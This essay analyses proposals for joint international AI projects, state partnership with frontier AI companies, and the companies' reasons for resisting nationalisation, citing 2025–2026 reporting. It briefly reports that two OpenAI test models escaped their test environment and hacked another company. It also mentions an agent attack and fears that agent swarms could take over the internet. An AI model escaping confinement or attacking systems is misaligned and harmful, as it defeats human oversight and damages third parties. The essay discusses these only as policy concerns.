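They would also need a way to enforce the result. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, perhaps using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In the simplest form of this method, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one other point on the line. A single point is useless because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line and reveal the secret. Curves of higher degree require more points. If the founders used a curve that required six points, the United States could not unlock the weights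 without five allies.

However, a model has to be unlocked to run. Brundage notes that the protected areas of today's chips are too small for a full-sized frontier model, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, so the United States might be able to seize a model while it was running. Forethought proposes giving every founder's leaders access to switches that disable the data centres, but it suspects that Washington would refuse. As a fallback, it proposes that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The allies could then reduce the project's capacity, but they could not stop a model from running on US-owned chips.

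### Why the United States would share its lead

The most serious objection is that the United States already leads in AI and has little reason to let others in. Forethought replies that partners would share the cost, bring talented researchers who might refuse to help another country dominate their own, and secure the supply of chips. It also says the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". This is probably the best argument for persuading Washington to support the project, but it makes it harder to believe the promise that no country would control superintelligence.

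Allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other countries could close their markets to American AI or build a joint rival, as European countries did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought accepts that many of these threats look unlikely now. They become more plausible if leaders expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as on the scale of electricity or the internet.

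The objection holds for now, because the Trump administration created the Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead, and allies that depend on the United States for protection would take a great risk by cutting off the country's chip supply. Forethought's plan makes more sense as something to keep ready in case a crisis changes American opinion, which is partly why Forethought wrote the treaty in such detail.

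### Leaks and delays

More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging Soviet spy at Los Alamos, came there with the British team. Splitting up the weights would help protect a finished model, but it would not stop a researcher from taking home the method for building one. To limit the damage from leaks, Brundage proposes testing a system in which each group knows only some of the project's methods. He admits that too much internal secrecy could make the project impossible for outsiders to trust.

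Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, take the high-security laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses as a model for running a joint AI laboratory. These laboratories show how to control access to a dangerous place, but staff at an AI laboratory could also carry ideas out in their heads. A joint project would probably leak more than a well-guarded national one. Leaks would do much more harm to a project that relies on staying ahead than to one that intends to share its results.

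Treaties are slow, and in the United States a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Europe can avoid the delay with a Joint Undertaking, but that is a tool of EU law and would not bind the United States. Brundage's gradual approach could begin without a treaty, but it would not stop companies from staying out. Delay would hurt Forethought's plan most, because the project would not have a monopoly until many countries had banned training outside it. If AGI arrived within two or three years, as supporters of a crash programme expect, there would hardly be time to negotiate a treaty.

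### An inspection agency as the first step

Some critics of all these plans would start with an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA issues nuclear safety standards and checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it does not run their reactors. An AI agency would check that developers respected agreed limits, for instance on models that can break into critical systems on their own. Companies would keep their models and customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for something similar.

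These critics think the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforceable rules, and that another laboratory would not provide them. They also expect rival chief executives to accept inspectors more readily than a merger. Nuclear history supports them to some extent. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, failed, while the more modest IAEA opened in 1957 and still operates. Brundage concedes that his own plan resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way. He sees some hope because AI began in companies, not armies, and few suppliers can make the equipment for advanced chips.

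Supporters of a joint project can answer that an inspection agency would not bring the best safety researchers together or share the profits, and that companies would keep racing up to whatever limit the agency set. Inspectors would also need access to the training itself.

But a joint project would need the same inspectors as an inspection agency. Forethought would let outside countries keep their benefits only if they had "verifiably" not trained large models without permission, which inspectors would have to check. Inspection would be useful even if governments never agreed on a joint project, and without it the members of a joint project would have to trust their rivals. An agency is therefore the better first step. Even a modest one would go beyond the White House Accord, under which companies choose their own auditors.

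## Why AI developers support state partnership

Any of these programmes would need help from the companies that build frontier models. Several heads of these companies have asked the state to do more, but their requests differ and usually fall well short of a government-led programme.

### How to read a company's position

The head of a company can say almost anything in an interview or on social media without committing the company to it. A filing in which a company asks officials for particular policies is better evidence of what it wants, because they might grant the request. A signed agreement is better still if it obliges the company to do something, but many, like the Genesis Mission memorandums, mostly record an interest in working together.

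Employees may also take a position that their employer does not. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. But Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

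### Power, land and capital

According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned in late 2025 to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected its annual revenue to reach $20 billion by the end of that year. It would have to raise much of the difference from investors and lenders, and government help could make raising that money cheaper.

OpenAI has reportedly been interested in public money since 2017. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises an account in *The New Yorker* alleging that Altman told US officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used this to argue for funding OpenAI. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch".

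In a second story from the same magazine, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested that the company could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which it would be dangerous for any nation not to pay. OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous" and says that staff only discussed ideas at a high level, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*.

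Both accounts are second-hand. If the first is accurate, an AI company was citing an unproven Chinese crash programme to raise money seven years before the congressional commission called for an American one. Officials should therefore look for independent evidence when a developer tells them that China is racing.

OpenAI's requests of October 2025 are on paper. Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, about double the American figure. His other requests included:

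- extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid;
- grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of scarce equipment, such as transformers and cables;
- a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other raw materials;
- faster environmental reviews for AI projects on federal land.

Congress had raised the tax credit to 35% of qualifying investment, so the owner of a $10 billion data centre could receive up to $3.5 billion.

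On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that she wanted a government "backstop" or "guarantee" for the company's infrastructure loans, according to ITPro's *'Governments should not pick winners or losers'*. Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest and taxpayers carry the risk. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, since at least five major companies could replace one that failed. Friar withdrew her remark within hours, The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Denies Federal Guarantees Letter Shows OpenAI Requested* reports.

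Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*). He suggested that the government build and own its own data centres and keep the benefits for the public. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, pointed to the October letter and accused Altman of dishonesty.

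The letter requests guarantees for manufacturers, not for OpenAI's own sites, which supports Altman on the narrow point. But it also asks for a tax credit for AI data centres, so the company wanted a subsidy even if it did not want guarantees for its own sites. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, blurred this distinction. In a letter of 18 November to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, which the committee published, she wrote that OpenAI had asked for guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centres. OpenAI had proposed using that law to support manufacturing and the stockpile of materials, though her objection to the tax credit was accurate.

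More broadly, Warren feared that OpenAI would borrow so much that the government could not let it fail. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) quotes her comparing OpenAI to earlier companies that took on debt, made risky bets and then demanded a bailout. Such a bailout can happen even if nobody asked for a guarantee in advance.

The October requests would leave OpenAI in charge of its models while the state lowered its costs. Altman's idea of public data centres would give the state a much larger role. Those data centres could support a government-led programme if officials also chose which models to train there.

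### A steady customer

Governments buy a lot of software and tend to keep suppliers for years. In his letter, Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centres for military and intelligence work. He argued that agencies had too few advanced chips in their classified systems. OpenAI also asked for faster security reviews of new software at the Department of War. In February 2026, it agreed to let the department use its models on classified networks.

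Classified Stargate could fill a gap, but it would also help OpenAI win business from the large cloud companies. The letter presents freedom from those companies' constraints as an advantage for the government, but an agency that moved its secret work into data centres designed around one developer's models might find that developer just as hard to leave. The government would contribute mainly a promise of future demand, which investors would probably want in writing before paying for specialised buildings.

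The tools and computing credits that companies give to the Genesis Mission may serve a similar purpose, because scientists who build their methods around one company's model have a reason to pay for it when the credits run out. In all these cases the state is mainly a customer.

### Theft and foreign rivals

A company can encrypt its model weights and vet its staff, but it cannot restrict another country's access to chips or retaliate against a foreign intelligence service. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, therefore wants the state to do more against theft and competition from China. In September 2026 he backed limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Distillation means training one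 model on another's answers, which lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights.

Such policies would also shield Anthropic from Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. Either motive would lead Anthropic to make the same request, so readers cannot tell from the request which matters more to the company. The case for export controls has to rest on whether they make theft and military misuse harder.

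Governments can also use export powers against the companies that ask for them. In 2026 the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

### Democratic legitimacy

Companies that expect to build AGI also have to explain why a few unelected executives should decide how the world uses it. Altman gave the most far-reaching answer on 28 February 2026, while taking questions on X about OpenAI's Pentagon deal. OpenAI had announced the deal hours after the administration said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Many OpenAI employees had publicly supported Anthropic.

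OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that several questions he was asked were really about nationalisation, and that he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He added, "It doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory." He was surprised that critics trusted technology executives more than officials who answer to Congress and voters, and said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

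Taken literally, Altman's remark implies a state-run laboratory or a joint programme under firm state control. OpenAI asked for neither in its October letter. It wanted the state to help with electricity, equipment and demand while the company went on building the models. Altman may sincerely prefer a government project, but he lost nothing by saying so because he considered one unlikely.

The argument was also convenient, because a company that defers to elected officials has an answer when people object to how the officials use its models. But Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman promised not to take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, arguing that it would violate the Constitution. Semafor contrasts his general deference with Anthropic's apparent belief that it has a moral duty to check the government,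 but on surveillance, at least, Altman claimed a similar right to refuse.

### Help in slowing a race

A developer that slows down on its own may lose customers and researchers to a rival that continues, and the world will still get a dangerous model. The state can make all developers slow down together. American developers are better placed to do this than the rival countries in *The Manhattan Trap*, because one government has authority over all of them and could punish a company that broke an agreement.

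*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter from July 2026, warns that companies could be close to automating AI research, which might push progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It says society may therefore need to slow down to gain time, but each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

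OpenAI had disclosed the week before that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. The list of signatories grew from 1,171 in one version to 1,224 in another, and included Amodei, several Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But the signatories ask only for the means to slow down later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points this out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and considers it one reason so many people could sign.

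Many AI developers support state partnership, but their views on it differ. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government steps in.

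In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

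1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

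Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other developers. The second needs government support because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third is a matter for diplomats. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader rules on pace. This would make the state a strict regulator with the power to limit how fast a company moves, a power that no layer of the White House Accord provides. Companies would still choose, pay for and own their models.

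Altman agreed that pacing is needed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", so the developers asking for the state's help currently face a government unwilling to give it.

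Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. In Karpf's account, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay. Karpf also expects the evaluators to be weak, because they will work beside Anthropic's staff on the same data for perhaps a fifth of the pay, and many will end up applying for jobs there. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it, backed by heavy fines.

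The early evidence partly supports Karpf. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect commercial secrets. This strengthens the case for a law, which Amodei now says he wants.

### Influence over the rules

A company that helps design a regulator can try to make the rules both workable and favourable to itself. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favoured a CERN-like international collaboration on the last steps to AGI, together with an inspection agency like the IAEA. Governments would share in building the technology, and Google would presumably have to bring some of its most valuable research into a common project.

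Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 would cost Google much less. He wants a US Frontier AI Standards Body similar to FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could slow the industry if necessary.

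Under this proposal, the state would supervise an oversight body funded by the industry. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea. Foreign developers' reasons for accepting an American body are less clear, apart from keeping access to the US market. China has called for a global organisation open to every country.

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those made by start-ups and universities, which weakens the complaint that big companies want to burden small ones with paperwork. The rules would apply to a start-up only when its models approached the frontier, but it would then face tests that its largest competitors had paid for and probably helped to write. Karpf objects to letting the industry design its own oversight at all, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already be much tougher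 on AI companies.

OpenAI wants more legal protection for AI companies than Anthropic does. In October 2025 OpenAI asked that companies which volunteer to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, be exempt from state laws on frontier safety. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care.

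### Subsidy and protection from competitors

The charge that developers want a subsidy fits the tax credit OpenAI proposed well, since the money would go to data centres like the ones the company needs, but it fits the pacing proposals poorly because they include no request for public money. A subsidy can still be worthwhile. New power lines would serve other users too, so a government might reasonably help to build them even if OpenAI was the first to request them.

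Protection from competitors is harder to judge as a motive, because the same rule can make the public safer and hurt a rival, but whom a proposal would bind offers some evidence. Chip controls restrict Anthropic's Chinese rivals and have little effect on Anthropic. A law on embedded evaluators would burden other companies more than Anthropic, which has already let them in. But a speed limit on self-improving AI would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as anyone else, and would hold back a leading company more than one that was far behind. The support of Altman and Hassabis is also some evidence against the idea that Amodei's plan mainly protects his own lead, though a smaller developer might see it as protecting all three.

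Apart from Altman's remark about a government project, OpenAI's public requests would leave the company in control of its models. In July 2026 it was reportedly in very early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would then have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Later that month OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on pacing the industry.

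## Why AI developers resist state control

Most developers that ask for public money, electricity or export controls still want to decide what they build and who may use it. Few have argued publicly against a state-run AGI project, so the best evidence of their reasons comes from interviews, staff letters and the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering.

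Anthropic had to disclose its risks to investors, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the disclosure fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. These pages are more reliable than an interview because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. But companies also list remote dangers to protect themselves, so a warning in a prospectus does not mean that Anthropic expects the event.

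### Losing a say over how models are used

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's resistance in a CBS News interview on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of what the Department of War wanted to do with its models but refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which fire without any human involvement (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

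Amodei objects to surveillance because he thinks the law has fallen behind. Agencies can legally buy data that private firms have collected, which mattered little while nobody could analyse it all. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that its analysts had searched purchased phone-location data on Americans without a warrant in five investigations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). AI could let agencies search everyone's data at once. Amodei also thinks current models are too unpredictable to use in weapons, and that nobody has settled who would oversee an army of drones. He accepts that democracies may need such weapons one day.

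OpenAI also says its contracts would not oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said so on 28 February in reply to a software developer, and added, "We control which models we deploy," according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Around the same time, 856 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter urging their employers to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

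The best answer to developers who resist state control is that elected officials should decide how a country defends itself. Trump accused Anthropic of placing its terms of service above the Constitution, and government lawyers argued that the company posed an "unacceptable risk" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). A commander cannot easily plan an operation with a supplier that may object halfway through. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said there was "never a sense" that anyone would use the models for domestic surveillance (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*).

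If Karp is right, a ban on domestic surveillance would have constrained the Pentagon very little. The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both limits in principle, which suggests that the two sides were fighting largely over who had the final say. The democratic argument is strong on that point, but weaker where Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible. A statute would settle the matter better than a contract, but until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal is among the few limits available.

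### Losing products, profits and foreign customers

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Commerce lifted the restrictions late that month and the models returned, but Anthropic told investors it could happen again. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) drew the lesson for shareholders that the government can shut the company down.

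A state-run project could permanently deprive an AI developer of its commercial revenue. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Its revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was $35 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the government's share would be less than $350 million. The company has promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If it gave up its commercial customers to work for the state, the state would have to pay those bills.

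The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, and a developer could also work for a fee, as Apollo's contractors did. Shareholders might still lose heavily. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that the government might gain control for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell shares. Money would also not replace the founders' voting power. Their special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues.

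### Slower decisions

Developers rarely make this objection openly, but they imply it when they ask for faster environmental and security reviews, as OpenAI did, or praise an order requesting one month of early access to new models instead of three.

Anthropic has a particular reason to fear delay. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's business plan depends on AI doing more and more of the work of building better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company that improves its product every few weeks would find it very hard to wait for Congress to vote on a budget or for several agencies to approve a training run.

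But Amodei wants AI to progress more slowly, so delay cannot be his whole objection. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the rest of the industry to slow down too. It fears being slower than its competitors. A centralised project that replaced every American developer would leave only foreign competitors. The state can also move quickly, as it did in the Manhattan Project.

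### Secrecy and foreign staff

Aschenbrenner expects a state project to move researchers to a secure site and vet them. Many would not pass the vetting or would not want to move. Anthropic lists visa decisions that could affect its employees among its political risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. A project that applied the June export rule to its own staff would have to exclude every researcher without American citizenship or a similar status.

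Even those who passed might object to the work. Phillip Torrone of the electronics company Adafruit, quoted by Slashdot, compares the present dispute to the Manhattan Project scientists' attempt to set conditions on the use of the bomb. Szilárd and his colleagues had hardly any other way to press their case. An AI researcher today can leave for a competitor, and employers know it. A centralised project would remove that option, at least within the United States, so staff have good reason to oppose one even if their employers would be well paid.

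There is less evidence for this reason than for the others. No major developer appears to have objected that a state project would end publication, and the objection would be awkward to make because developers already keep their most valuable methods secret from one another. Supporters of a state project can also point out that the Manhattan Project relied on refugees and a British team. A government that needed foreign researchers could make exceptions for them, or leave them where they work now and tighten security there. It would then have to accept a greater risk of theft.

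### Changes of government

Anthropic warns investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Newsbeast adds that this could include investigations, selective enforcement of rules and unfavourable treatment when agencies buy software.

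A government can change how it treats an AI developer without an election. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in June his administration restricted their export. In late September he had dinner with Amodei, two days before they both signed the White House Accord. Such changes would affect a developer much more if it depended on the state for money and chips. After an election, a new president could also replace the leaders of a government-led project or change its purpose.

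All of this happened to a private company that earns almost nothing from the government, which weakens this reason for resisting state control. Independence did not protect Anthropic, and a law or treaty with fixed funding, like the one that governs CERN, might protect a public project better. Voters control a government by replacing it, so a developer that wants protection from changes of government is partly asking to be free of voters' control.

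An independent company can protect itself by suing the government, which a state laboratory could hardly do when the administration appoints its director. Nolan reports that Anthropic persuaded a federal judge in August that the government had retaliated against it for its views, although a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September.

### What a state could do with sole control

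In September 2026, Amodei came closest to a direct answer on a state-run AGI project. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said he was uncomfortable with private companies building such a powerful technology, but that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He would prefer democracies to govern it together. He also told CNN that AI "belongs to all of us" and that government oversight and private control needed to be better balanced, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

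Sam Altman made a similar point that month when he described a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting too much power gather in one company, person or country, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. This fits poorly with his remark in February that a government project might be better, unless he meant a government under very strong checks.

Anthropic's founders are more guarded in the letter that opens their prospectus. They warn that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and promise to help "free societies" act as a counterweight. Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the founders don't explain the warning and that the danger is not confined to foreign dictatorships. Anthropic has refused to assist with domestic surveillance, which suggests that it agrees with him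 more than its founders acknowledge in the letter.

One reply is that private control is also concentrated, since seven unelected founders control Anthropic. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not hold it. Amodei's answer is joint control by democracies, so that no single company or government controls AI, but Anthropic has not said publicly how much of its own control it would hand over.

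### Karp's warning

In early March 2026 Karp told a conference in Washington that companies' resistance could bring about the state control they fear. He said that if the industry took away "everyone's white-collar job" and also refused to serve the military, it should expect "nationalization of our technology". He used a slur for anyone who disagreed. The investment firm a16z, which hosted the conference, published the recording as *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026).

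Karp predicted a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree on nothing except that the state should take over the technology industry. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, notes that Karp described the threatened workers as highly educated and mostly Democratic. Presumably their anger would drive support for a takeover on the left, while conservatives' anger at companies that refuse the military would drive it on the right.

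Karp had a commercial interest in AI developers giving way to the Pentagon. His company, Palantir, sells the military and intelligence agencies a platform that runs on other companies' frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude. If the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Palantir would have to rebuild its product around other models in the middle of its contracts.

Futurism reported that Elon Musk answered "Good point" on social media. He seems to have agreed with the prediction, but his reply does not show whether he would oppose nationalisation or whether xAI would act to avoid it.

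Only part of the warning has come true. Ackerman's October article gives the threat to jobs as one reason for nationalisation, as Karp expected from the left. The right has not joined the call. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, writing for the free-market think tank, argues that every communications revolution brings calls for political control and that the country should reject the current ones. On 16 September, an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whether the government should own part of the AI companies, and he said "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Six months earlier, his department had blacklisted Anthropic to punish it for refusing the administration, but the administration did not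 try to own the company.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Neither Google nor Meta appears to have taken a public company position on nationalisation or a state-run AGI project. The closest thing to one from Google is Demis Hassabis's support in 2025 for an international collaboration on the last steps to AGI. His more recent proposal would leave development with the companies. The hundreds of Google employees who signed the letter on military use spoke only for themselves.

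Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in September that a handful of companies should not control AI, and called for broad access to both open and closed models. The same objection would apply to a single state project, but he did not discuss one. Broad access also suits his company commercially, since Anthropic alone plans to spend $31 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

Musk's reply to Karp is the only known indication of xAI's view. The White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place. According to Mint, SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business. SpaceX therefore has more to lose from a public refusal than Anthropic had.

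### Partnership and refusal in the same company

OpenAI's letter of October 2025 asked for public help with data centres and electricity, and for companies in federal testing to be exempt from state safety laws. OpenAI can argue that one federal test is better than fifty sets of rules. But taxpayers who cover up to 35% of the cost of a data centre could reasonably expect some say over the models trained there, and Mulligan's answer leaves that say with the company. A small public stake might appeal to OpenAI as a compromise. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that non-voting shares could give AI companies political cover while leaving them in charge.

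Anthropic welcomes more oversight than OpenAI does. Amodei wants the law to require audits and resident evaluators, and the founders' letter lists work for governments on child services, social security, cybersecurity and intelligence collection. Yet Anthropic kept its two refusals when the Department of War suggested that it might override them using the Defense Production Act. The two positions are consistent because in both cases Anthropic wants limits on models it does not fully trust. Anthropic told investors that the refusals had cost it revenue, which makes them better evidence of its views than any interview.

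| Developer | Accepts | Refuses or opposes | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tax credits and help with electricity; military use on classified networks | State frontier-safety laws for companies in federal testing; any duty to hand over an AGI under its contracts | Lehane's letter, October 2025; Mulligan, 28 February 2026, in Slashdot |
| Anthropic | Nearly all military uses; mandatory audits and evaluators | Domestic mass surveillance; fully autonomous weapons; sole control by one government | Amodei, 27 February 2026, in CBS News; September 2026, in CBS News; his November 2026 essay |
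| Google | An industry-funded standards body; in 2025, an international project for the last steps to AGI | Military uses that break its terms of service; no known statement on nationalisation | Hassabis, 2025 and July 2026; Gioino, March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Deliberate pacing | Control of AI by a handful of companies; no known statement on nationalisation | Nadella, September 2026, in Asianet Newsable |
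| xAI | The White House Accord | Military uses that break its terms of service; no known statement beyond Musk's "Good point" | Musk's signature, 29 September 2026; Gioino and Futurism, March 2026 |
| Meta | The White House Accord | Nothing known | Zuckerberg's signature, 29 September 2026 |

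## How much control a developer keeps under state partnership

A developer that works with the government can give up control over some decisions and keep it over others. Anthropic, for example, let the Pentagon use its model Claude for nearly everything but fought over two uses. A developer's independence depends on who controls at least seven separate decisions, and American law gives the government different ways to take them over.

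| Decision | Main legal means | How far the government can go |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Contract terms; Defense Production Act | It can order a model and pay for it. Nobody has tested whether it can force a developer to train one. |
| Whom to hire | Security clearances; export controls | It can keep people out of secret work, and foreign staff away from controlled technology. |
| What to publish | Classification; contract terms | It can keep work done for the state secret, but rarely a company's own research. |
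| Whom to sell to | Export controls; Defense Production Act; supply-chain-risk designation | It can block foreign sales, put its own orders first, and keep a product out of defence work. |
| Which uses to forbid | Contract terms; Defense Production Act | It can refuse to buy on the developer's terms. Nobody has tested whether it can override them. |
| When to release | Export controls; contract terms | It can block foreign access, which may hold up a release at home. It has no general power to license models. |
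| When to withdraw | Export controls; possession of the weights | It can force a withdrawal, and it can go on running a copy that it holds. |

### Contract terms

A contract can cover all seven decisions if the developer signs it. Under long-standing defence buying rules, officials are supposed to accept a software seller's usual licence unless it conflicts with federal law or does not meet their needs. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, set a firmer rule for AI. Every contract his department uses to buy AI services must allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

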